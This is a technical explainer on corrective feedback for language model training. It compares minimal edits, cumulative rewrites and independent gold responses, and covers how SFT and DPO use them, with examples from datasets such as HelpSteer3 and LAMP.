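# Minimal edits versus full rewrites as formats for corrective feedback

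## Targeted edits, cumulative rewrites and independent gold responses

In language model training, corrective feedback means giving a model a better version of something it got wrong. A person or a second model writes the better version, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to produce such text more often. The writer can keep most of the original and fix only the fault, or ignore the original and write a new answer. The choice affects what the model learns, because an edit shows where the fault is, while a new answer gives a complete example of good work.

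Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how long sunlight takes to reach Earth and gets this answer:

> Great question! Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second. The Sun is about 150 million kilometres away. So sunlight takes about eight seconds to reach us.

The answer gets the speed and distance right but the travel time wrong. The journey takes a little over eight minutes. The answer also opens with an empty compliment and leaves what the reader asked about until last. Here are three ways to correct it.

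| Format | Corrected answer | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted edit | Great question! Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second. The Sun is about 150 million kilometres away. So sunlight takes about eight *minutes* to reach us. | 1 |
| Cumulative rewrite | Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach us. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away. | 18 |
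| Independent gold response | It takes roughly 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Earth orbits about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, and light covers 300,000 kilometres every second, so the trip lasts 500 seconds. | 27 |

A targeted edit, which many papers call a minimal edit, changes only the faulty part of the model's response. A cumulative rewrite is the model's response after an editor has fixed every fault in it, so it may look quite different from the original. An independent gold response starts from the question alone, and its writer doesn't need to see the model's response.

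Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The table counts whole words and ignores capitals and punctuation. Moving the last sentence to the front accounts for 17 of the rewrite's 18 edits. Edit distance has no operation for moving text, so the move counts as nine deletions at the end and eight insertions or substitutions at the front. The remaining edit is the new "and". The distance would still be 18 if the rewrite had left the factual error in. The gold response is 27 edits away from the flawed answer, which is 27 words long.

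In papers that compare edits with a "full rewrite", the term can refer to either a cumulative rewrite or an independent gold response. In grammar correction, for example, the "rewrite" prompt in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) instructs a model to restructure an existing sentence while preserving its meaning, so the result is not an independent gold response.

The word "minimal" is also used loosely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo make minimal revisions to answers from a weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but it also drops a closing question and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Across the dataset, the revisions differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, about 69 per cent of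 the 1,607-character difference for answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. The three formats are better thought of as ranges on a scale than as separate categories.

### How training uses a corrected answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* describes as words, pieces of words or characters. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(*y* | *x*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

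Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a target response. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from an AI company, each token in the target affects the model in proportion to how unlikely the model was to write it. If the target is the targeted edit, the word "minutes" should therefore have most of the effect, since the model wrote the other 26 words itself. But SFT also trains the model to imitate "Great question!", which is still in the target.

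Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the early recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers ran SFT, trained a reward model on preference pairs, and then optimized the language model against the reward model. A reward model scores a response to a prompt. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely.

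Reliable reward models are hard to train, and as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a poor one can badly affect the training that follows. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), leaves the reward model out and trains on the pairs themselves. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

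Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls whenever the preferred response's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls by a larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

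It also matters whether the text is on-policy, meaning that the model in training produced it or would be likely to. The RLHF Book distinguishes a strict sense, in which the text comes from exactly the current version of the model, from a looser one that also includes text from an earlier checkpoint, such as the model just before preference training. A model that learns only from other people's text is trained on situations it will seldom meet. Thinking Machines explains that one early mistake of the model's own can then lead it further and further from anything it saw in training. In the sunlight example, the targeted edit is almost wholly on-policy, but the gold response probably isn't, unless the model happens to write in that style.

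Another problem is credit assignment, or working out which parts of a response caused its success or failure. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result of each game but not which moves lost it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, compares several attempts at one prompt. If the sunlight answer fails, GRPO applies the same penalty to every token, including the ones that state the speed of light correctly.

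Preference pairs can have a milder form of the same problem. The gold response differs from the flawed answer in fact, tone, order, length and notation, and nothing in the pair shows that the factual difference is the one that matters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore recommend minimal revisions, which leave fewer irrelevant differences between the two responses.

### One correction as target, winner or measurement

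Any of these methods can use the same correction. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for the logs of writing and coding assistants, where users routinely fix a response *y*, producing an edited version *y′*.

The simplest way to use an edit is to run SFT on *y′* and ignore *y*. This works well if the user fixed everything, but otherwise the model also learns the faults that remain.

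The same edit can instead supply a preference pair, with *y′* as the winner and *y* as the loser. The edited response then only has to be better than the original. Misra and colleagues stress that preference methods usually assume two independent samples from the model, whereas here the model wrote one response and the user edited it to produce the other.

The remaining option uses only the size of the correction, treating the edit distance between *y* and *y′* as a penalty. A second model learns to predict this penalty for new responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards responses that users would leave unedited. This assumes that a worse response needs more editing, which the sunlight example shows can be unreliable. Correcting an answer that is wrong by a factor of sixty gives a penalty of 1, while deleting the harmless greeting would give 2. The penalty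 also depends on the editor, since the same flawed answer gets 1 after a targeted edit and 18 after a cumulative rewrite.

Misra and colleagues analysed the cost method mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it was difficult to implement. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a paper on code repair, does use edit distance as a training signal. The model is the editor, and its reward combines a term for whether the repaired program runs correctly (weight 0.1) with a term for edit distance (weight 1.0). A repair that fails gets a flat −0.2. This reward is meant to teach the model restraint when it edits, rather than to teach it to produce work that needs fewer edits.

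### Training on refinements, and what replaced it

Some early work on language-model corrections had the model do the correcting. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote feedback on 100 InstructGPT summaries of Reddit posts. For each summary, they gave InstructGPT the post, the summary and the feedback, sampled 20 refined summaries, and kept the one closest in meaning to the feedback, as measured by embeddings (numerical representations of text). They then ran SFT on the chosen refinements, using GPT-3 because OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning of InstructGPT.

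Human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 51 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the unrefined summaries. The method needed a large model. In a test on removing specified words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, and no smaller model exceeded 9 per cent. The refinements did not have to stay close to the original summaries, so they belong somewhere between targeted edits and cumulative rewrites.

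*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the larger follow-up, compared refinements with something close to gold responses. Paid annotators gave feedback on up to 5,000 model summaries and also wrote an ideal summary of each post from scratch. The human summaries were better, addressing the annotator's main complaint 74 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the refinements. Yet the model trained on refinements did slightly better, beating human reference summaries 31.3 per cent of the time, against 28.9 per cent for the model trained on human summaries.

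That gap is small, given standard errors of 1.7 points on each figure. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements were easier for the model to approximate, which fits the model's lower loss on them. But training on refinements moved the model further from its starting point than training on human summaries did, the opposite of what they expected. The earlier result from 100 samples also did not hold up. With 100 pieces of crowd-written feedback, the trained model did worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the original summaries.

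*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method, SFT on successful refinements, is a special case of a broader reinforcement learning method. In the special case, each refinement earns a reward of 1 or 0, and the model learns nothing from failures. The paper's version subtracts the average reward of the model's first attempts, so the model learns from failures too. It outperformed SFT on successful refinements on a logic puzzle and on competition mathematics.

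Other work dispenses with the refined text. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put feedback such as a runtime error into the model's prompt and have the same model re-score the answer it already gave. Each token $y_t$ then receives its own credit:

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *f* is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If the feedback on the sunlight answer were "check your units", the word "seconds" should become much less likely and most other words should barely change, so the penalty would fall about where a targeted edit would. On a set of competitive programming problems the method reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, against 41.2 per cent for GRPO.

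In self-distillation, the choice of feedback format becomes a choice of what to put in the prompt. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares a complete reference solution, serving as the gold response, with a critique that copies the model's correct steps word for word and repairs the wrong ones. The reference solution made almost every token in the model's attempts look worse, even when the attempt was entirely correct, because it was phrased differently. The critique led to 35.8 per cent accuracy and the reference solution to 30.6 per cent. This is encouraging for edits, but the test had only 30 problems, so the gap is about one and a half problems. Kara and Ersoy also used those same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint.

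A still newer version, *Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026), instructs a teacher model to correct a student's geometry solution with the smallest possible edits. The teacher never writes the correction. It only scores the student's tokens, and training uses the tokens to which it gives a lower probability than the student did, about 2 per cent of those in wrong answers. The student solved 55 per cent of test problems, compared with 49 per cent when the teacher had a description of the diagram but no instruction to edit. The difference can't be attributed to the instruction alone, because the editing teacher also had a reference solution and the student earned a separate reward for correct answers.

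On-policy distillation is the general method in which a teacher scores each token of the student's own text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes it as a core technique in the later stages of training. The teacher can be the model itself plus feedback, but *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of these objectives, moving a model towards a better-informed and higher-scoring copy of itself need not improve it.

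Targeted edits stay close to what the model would write anyway and correct the fault where it occurs, although even a small edit can carry a superficial cue. Cumulative rewrites also keep much of the model's own material, but they fix the tone and order along with the fact, so the model doesn't learn to imitate a partly corrected answer. An independent gold response doesn't build on the first attempt, which helps most when that attempt went wrong from the start and contains little worth keeping.

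## Who makes the correction, what it costs and how much gets changed

The sunlight answer had only one wrong word, which any editor who checked the sum would find. Most responses that developers want corrected are longer, and editors disagree about what is wrong with them. How much of a draft editors keep depends on who they are, what instructions and pay they get, and whether the draft was worth keeping.

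Some developers first collected edits as an addition to preference labelling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators compared two responses and could then improve the better one, by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some of Meta's prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top. Later projects made edits the main product and recorded much more about each one.

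### From written feedback to an edit

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had some people criticise responses and others edit them. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had a range of models write two responses to each. Three to five annotators then wrote feedback on every response, in 2 to 10 sentences that opened with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could look up facts but could not use language models. The team kept the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most closely, because outlying verdicts were usually mistakes.

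A separate group of annotators used that feedback to edit the responses. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to fix, and those that most had rated not helpful, since these needed to be completely rewritten. The dataset therefore covers the middle of the quality range and doesn't show how editors would handle very poor responses.

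Each editor also wrote a summary of the changes. The team had no record of which feedback an editor had acted on, so they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare the summary with each piece of feedback and dropped any piece the summary did not address. Each finished example contains the prompt, the original response, the edited response and, on average, 2.3 pieces of feedback. There are 14,461 such examples, alongside a larger set of 81,642 responses with feedback.

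Edited responses averaged 1,813 characters, against 1,643 for the originals. Nearly all the growth came from programming answers, where editors probably added comments and handled cases the original had missed. For other responses, the average length changed by less than 100 characters. The edits could still be large, since an editor can replace a paragraph with another of the same length. The changes in length also had a standard deviation of about 900 characters, so many responses grew or shrank a great deal.

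Some editors ignored the feedback and fixed what they thought was wrong instead. The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to effort, because an editor who admits a serious fault then has to repair it, while a critic only has to point it out. The off-target edits also shortened responses by 122 characters on average, and deleting text is easier than writing it.

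The team had these tasks reworked and kept both versions. The resulting "edit preference" data covers 3,274 responses and pairs each good edit with a bad edit of the same response and with the unedited original. The team included the originals because its first editing model, trained by SFT to turn a draft and its feedback into the human edit, returned about 30 per cent of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy because human editors keep most of a draft, so copying predicts most of the target correctly. For the sunlight answer, a model that copied the draft would match the targeted edit on 26 words out of 27. The team then trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the plain copying stopped.

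The finished system has one model that writes feedback and another that edits the response. On Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts, the system raised the score of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from 85.0 to 87.0. An editor trained without any feedback scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited responses. Each score has a margin of about 1.5 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

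A comparison at larger scale favours editing more clearly. Choosing the best of 16 fresh responses scored 88.5. Editing eight responses, using 16 usable pieces of feedback for each, and then choosing the best scored 91.0 with roughly the same number of generated tokens. A different selection model raised the score to 92.7 in March 2025, just above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. In a small human evaluation with 44 usable prompts, annotators rated the edited system's answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

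Wang and colleagues also used the system's output as ordinary SFT targets. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but the stronger Nemotron model had written the drafts behind those targets, so much of the gain may come from imitating Nemotron. When they trained Nemotron on improved versions of its own drafts, its score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. This smaller gain is a fairer estimate of what the edits contributed, although it still includes the benefit of choosing the best of several candidates.

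### Professional writers as editors

HelpSteer3 drew on more than 7,000 annotators. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, used 18, all with formal training in creative writing. Like D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, they prefer pairs whose responses are easy to compare. They add that choosing between two poor responses does little to improve a model.

The researchers took paragraphs from publications such as the *New Yorker* and the *New York Times*, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote new paragraphs from the instructions. In the editing interface, a writer selected a stretch of text, typed a replacement and labelled the fault. Eight writers in a pilot study had come up with 50 categories of fault, which the researchers merged into seven labels, including cliché, purple prose, redundant exposition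 and lack of detail.

The resulting dataset, called LAMP, has 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or seven to eight edits per paragraph of about 205 words. It also records the order in which the writer made the edits and quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. In a later comparison, expert judges tended to prefer the writers' edits over a language model's, and the model's edits over the unedited paragraphs.

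In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs from an enlarged version of LAMP. The best one reached 74 per cent accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality. Leading general models at the time, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Because the writers had scored each paragraph separately, the researchers could also train a model to rate a paragraph on its own, which would not be possible with preference labels alone.

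The researchers trained another model on the individual edits to find a weak passage, propose a replacement and assemble the new paragraph. They used it to generate several edited versions, which they ranked with the reward model. Nine experienced writers agreed with the ranking 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores were more than a point apart. That agreement is well below what would be needed to replace the experts, but the dataset of a thousand edited paragraphs is small.

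### Is editing cheaper than writing?

The LAMP writers worked in batches of 25 paragraphs. A batch typically took three hours and paid $100, or about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph. Whether that is cheap depends on how bad the draft is and how long the same writer would need to write 205 words of publishable fiction from scratch.

Translation offers better measurements because translators have been correcting machine drafts, or "post-editing", for decades. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context* (2010), Plitt and Masselot timed twelve translators on material from the software company Autodesk. With post-editing, they translated 74 per cent more text in the same time, which cut the time per sentence by about 43 per cent. All twelve became faster, though some gained far more than others.

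Translation suits editing because an editor can check the draft line by line against the source text, which determines what the translation has to mean. Someone who corrects a chatbot's answer may have to research the question first, which takes as long for an edit as for a new answer. HelpSteer3 divides that work among several people, but it pays for up to five critics as well as an editor.

The saving matters because money spent on edits could buy new examples instead. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this trade-off on yes/no reading questions. They had people make small changes to existing questions, which often changed the correct answer, and compared models trained on the edited questions with models trained on new questions bought for the same budget. Training on edited questions produced more robust models when an edited question cost clearly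 less than a new one.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) found no such saving in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. They collected sentence pairs for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some annotators wrote their sentences from scratch and others edited text they were given. The costs were similar, and models trained on the edited sentences did no better on other tasks. These results are compatible with those of Khashabi and colleagues, who treated the price of an edit as a variable and showed how low it has to be for editing to be worthwhile. Bowman and colleagues measured a case in which it was not low enough. Both papers concern training questions rather than corrected answers, so neither gives a price at which correcting a chatbot's response is worthwhile.

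### How a draft anchors its editor

Editors tend to stay close to the text they start from, an effect known as anchoring. They only have to decide whether the existing opening is good enough, which it often is, whereas a writer with a blank page has to choose among many. Changing the structure also takes more work than changing a phrase, because every later sentence may have to change with it.

Post-edited translations carry measurable traces of the machine output. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared them with translations written from scratch, across three datasets and five translation directions. The post-edited versions were simpler and more uniform, and kept more of the source language's patterns. Earlier studies had found post-edited translations as good as or better than fresh ones, but most of those studies counted errors, and an editor can remove every error while leaving these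 patterns in place.

An example from Chakrabarty and colleagues shows the same thing in fiction. The prompt is to describe a father and daughter's meal at a restaurant called Miyako's. The model's draft opens with the pair arriving, as they do every other Thursday, to the sound of chopsticks and a nod from the chef. The editor cuts the chopsticks and adds that the two have been coming for two years, since the mother died. This substantial change gives the scene a purpose, but the edited version still opens on a Thursday with the chef's nod. Another answer to the same prompt opens with the narrator parking the car, and its chef greets everyone at the bar in Japanese, whether or not they are Japanese. A series of local improvements to the model's draft probably wouldn't produce that version.

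The way researchers collect edits can strengthen or weaken anchoring. In LAMP's interface, writers select a passage and replace it, which suits local changes better than reordering. HelpSteer3's editors had a financial reason to leave large problems alone, but they also had feedback from people without that incentive. In either dataset, an edit is good evidence that the editor disliked the text that changed, but much weaker evidence that the remaining text was good, because the editor may have found it merely acceptable or not worth the trouble of fixing. Preference training on the original and edited versions gets no signal about faults that both share.

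### Minimal edits and fluency in grammar correction

Researchers in grammatical error correction have long argued over how far a correction should go. The traditional view is that a corrector should change only what is ungrammatical. Standard evaluation tools reflect this view. ERRANT, one of the most widely used, extracts a system's edits and compares them with those in a reference correction. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault took the other side in 2017 with JFLEG, a collection of sentences that people had corrected to be natural as well as grammatical.

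Language models made the argument matter in practice, because they often rewrite a sentence when asked to correct it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, published in September 2026, shows how poorly edit-matching can then rank corrections. Human judges had ranked 14 sets of corrections, placing fluent human rewrites first and GPT-3.5 second. ERRANT ranked the human rewrites last and GPT-3.5 twelfth. Rewriting explains only part of the disagreement, because ERRANT also ranked a set of minimal corrections by human experts thirteenth, while the judges had placed it fifth. Even an editor who changes very little can choose a valid fix that differs from the one in the reference.

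The paper's alternative is a reward model that scores a correction against the original sentence, without a reference. To train it, the researchers collected several corrections of each faulty sentence, including a minimal edit and a rewrite by GPT-4o. Three language models compared pairs of corrections, with instructions not to judge them by the amount of editing, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. The final training set included 1,161 pairs that compared a rewrite with a minimal edit, and the rewrite won in 601 of them (52 per cent).

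Three language models made the judgments behind this near-tie, and people may prefer rewrites more strongly. In a small audit, human annotators preferred the rewrite in 83 per cent of the cases where they reached a consensus, compared with 67 per cent for the models. The percentages imply only about a dozen such cases, too few to establish whether people and models differ.

More fluent corrections may also lose some of the original meaning. In 1,136 of the 2,400 training pairs, the correction that won overall was the one the judges considered less faithful to the original sentence. The judges had to pick a winner on faithfulness even when the difference was tiny, so this does not mean that nearly half the winners distorted the original. But faithfulness had little influence on the overall choice, whereas the more grammatical correction almost always won.

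Adding rewrites to the evaluator's training data made it about two percentage points more accurate at comparing rewriting systems with traditional ones, but less accurate at comparing two traditional systems, by 2.3 points on one set of human judgements and 3.7 on another. Training a model to score good rewrites highly seems to make it slightly worse at judging small differences between careful edits.

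### Do models make the edits requested?

Human edits are expensive, so many datasets in this field come from model editors. These models have their own form of anchoring. In the extreme case they return the draft unchanged, as HelpSteer3's first editor and at least one other did.

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, wanted to remove factual errors from summaries while keeping everything else. They fine-tuned small Llama models on corrections by GPT-4, which they told to make as few changes as possible. One refiner saw only the source document and the draft summary. For another, a separate detector first picked out the summaries with errors, so the refiner never had to decide whether to edit. In the full method, the refiner also received a critique that located each error, explained it and suggested a fix. The table gives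 the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Help given to the refiner | Short interview summaries left unchanged | Longer summaries left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 91% |
| Error detector | 75% | 84% |
| Error detector and written critique | 50% | 25% |

The detector passed about half of the short summaries and a quarter of the longer ones as correct, so these were not edited. The refiner with a critique changed nearly every summary it received. The refiner with only the detector returned about half of the short summaries and almost four-fifths of the longer ones unchanged, even though the detector had flagged all of them.

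Wadhwa and colleagues describe copying as the easy action for a model to learn. The unaided refiner's training data may have encouraged it, since half of the examples were correct summaries to be copied unchanged. But the refiner with the detector trained only on faulty summaries, and it still copied most of the longer ones. A model that cannot find the error is unlikely to improve a summary by changing it, and the written critique helps by identifying the error.

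When given a critique, the models made most of the requested fixes. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 50 refinements from each model by hand and found that the fine-tuned Llama 3 made 96 per cent of the fixes, GPT-4 made 92 per cent and the fine-tuned Llama 2 made 69 per cent.

The instruction to change as little as possible had less effect. When GPT-4 edited short summaries, which averaged 53 words, it made about 33 word-level insertions, deletions and substitutions, equal to 61 per cent of the summary's length. The fine-tuned Llama 3 made about 22, or 41 per cent. The "minimal" edits were therefore often large, as they were in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' dataset.

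A revision can fail because of the feedback rather than the editor. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by using tasks that a program can check completely. A model might have to write a text of an exact length that includes certain phrases, put given words in given positions, or produce a set number of sentences without using forbidden words. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation, for example by stating how many words to add or delete. The model had eight chances to revise.

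Average success across the three types of task ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 per cent. The twelve smaller models that the researchers ran themselves averaged 39.3 per cent.

Size does not explain all of this, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time and the larger Qwen3 32B 56.0 per cent. Differences between the first drafts do not explain all of it either. When several models revised the same drafts by Llama 3.1 8B to an exact length, Llama succeeded on 76.2 per cent of them and Qwen3 14B on 17.1 per cent. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback was to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty.

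Depending on the type of task, between 79 and 90 per cent of failed runs repeated an earlier draft character for character, and about half or more ended with three identical drafts in a row. To test whether the conversation history was hindering the models, Jiang and colleagues deleted everything except the current draft and its feedback. On the exact-length tasks, two models that had been repeating themselves became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7 and 8.3 per cent.

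A model that is bad at counting words may still be able to replace a wrong date. The high rates of compliance in Wadhwa and colleagues' summaries suggest that models can make such edits, at least when the feedback spells out the fix. Developers who use a small model to produce edits can automatically compare its output with the original to find exact copies. An edit that changes the wrong sentence is harder to detect, because someone has to check it against the feedback.

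## What preference training does with two nearly identical responses

The targeted edit of the sunlight answer keeps 26 of its 27 words. In SFT, these unchanged words take up part of each update, which weakens the correction. DPO can make them less likely, sometimes along with the correction.

### How much of an SFT update goes to the correction

To choose a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. SFT pushes up the logit of each token in the target response with a strength of 1 minus the token's current probability.

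Suppose a target response has 20 tokens and one of them, the correction, has a probability of 0.05. Its push is one minus that probability, or 0.95. If the target is an edit of the model's own response, the other 19 tokens might each have a probability of 0.9, for a combined push of 1.9. The correction then accounts for 0.95 of 2.85, or about 33 per cent of the total. In an independent response, the other tokens might each have a probability of only 0.3. Their combined push is then 13.3, and the correction's share falls to about 7 per cent.

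The remaining 93 per cent isn't necessarily wasted, because an independent response may contain other things worth learning. The correction's share of an edit also shrinks as the response gets longer, falling below 5 per cent in a 200-token edit with the same probabilities. These figures are only a guide, since all the pushes act on the same weights and can reinforce or oppose one another.

A developer can avoid the dilution by training on the changed words alone. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) does this with an SFT-style loss on the editor's replacement, given the text before the model's error.

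### The DPO margin, word by word

DPO's loss depends on a margin, the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. Both changes are sums over tokens. For a single token, the change is

$$\rho_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and the margin is

$$m = \beta \sum_t \rho_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_t \rho_t(y_l)$$

If an editor replaces one token, at position *k*, the sum splits into three parts:

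$$\frac{m}{\beta} = \underbrace{0}_{t<k} \; + \; \underbrace{\rho_k(y_w) - \rho_k(y_l)}_{\text{edited token}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{t>k} \left[\rho_t(y_w) - \rho_t(y_l)\right]}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

The two answers in the sunlight pair begin with the same 23 words. If each word counts as one token, each of these tokens follows the same text in both answers, so their terms cancel however much the model changes.

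The gradients from the two responses don't cancel at the edited word, because the model predicts different words there, "minutes" and "seconds", from the same context. DPO pushes the logit of "minutes" up and the logit of "seconds" down by equal amounts. Unlike in SFT, the size of these pushes depends only on the margin for the whole pair, not on how likely either word is at that point.

The last three words, "to reach us", are the same in both answers but follow different text. DPO makes them more likely after "minutes" and less likely after "seconds". The model's internal state is probably similar in both cases, so the two updates largely oppose each other but only partly cancel.

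A one-word edit therefore leaves DPO with very little text to build a margin from. Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and the later words cancel completely. For σ(*m*) to reach 0.9, the odds of "minutes" against "seconds" would have to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If "minutes" starts at a probability of 0.05, it can become at most 20 times more likely, so "seconds" would have to become about 170 million times less likely. The independent gold response begins differently from the flawed answer, so nothing cancels exactly, and the two texts contain 57 words in total. On average, each word would need to become only about one and a half times more or less likely.

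Training usually stops well before such extremes. But as long as the margin is small, the loss keeps lowering the rejected word's probability, even when the preferred word's probability can barely rise further.

### How a small edit can backfire

Because the first 23 words cancel exactly, DPO doesn't push on them directly. But the same weights produce every word, so an update aimed at "minutes" and "seconds" can still change the probabilities of the words before them. The loss doesn't correct this, because the margin stays the same when both copies of a shared word become less likely by the same amount.

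Preference training can lower the probability of the words after the edit more directly. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analyses pairs that differ by a single token. The analysis assumes that the shared continuation is more likely after the correct token than after the wrong one. Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.95 after "minutes" and 0.80 after "seconds". The preferred answer pushes the logit of "to" up by 0.05, and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.20. If both pushes act on the same weights, the net push is 0.15 downward. The same happens at every later shared word, so one early edit can greatly reduce the probability of a long correct continuation.

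Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda \max\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

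While the penalty applies, the preferred response counts 1 + λ times and the rejected one counts once, so the shared words no longer cancel. Training pushes their probability up until the preferred response is back to its starting probability.

The argument's assumption is more plausible when someone made the pair by inserting an error into a good answer, because the continuation was written to follow the correct token. But when an editor corrects the model's own response, the continuation was written to follow the error. The model wrote "to reach us" after "seconds", so those words will tend to be more likely after "seconds" than after the editor's replacement. Training may then push their probability up on net.

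### From "No" to "Yes"

A preferred response can lose probability even when it has no later words. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a one-token answer. They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

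| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

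The largest fall in probability is in the last row, where the two answers are opposites, but it did little harm because the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as one with a lower-case first letter or a space in front. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. When the two answers had similar meanings, much of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning, and they call this displacement catastrophic.

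In their explanation, a model computes each token's logit by comparing its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, with a stored vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The two vectors have much in common, presumably including whatever marks them as negative, and the subtraction removes it. The resulting direction can point away from "No" and towards tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning. Every other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its vector matches that direction.

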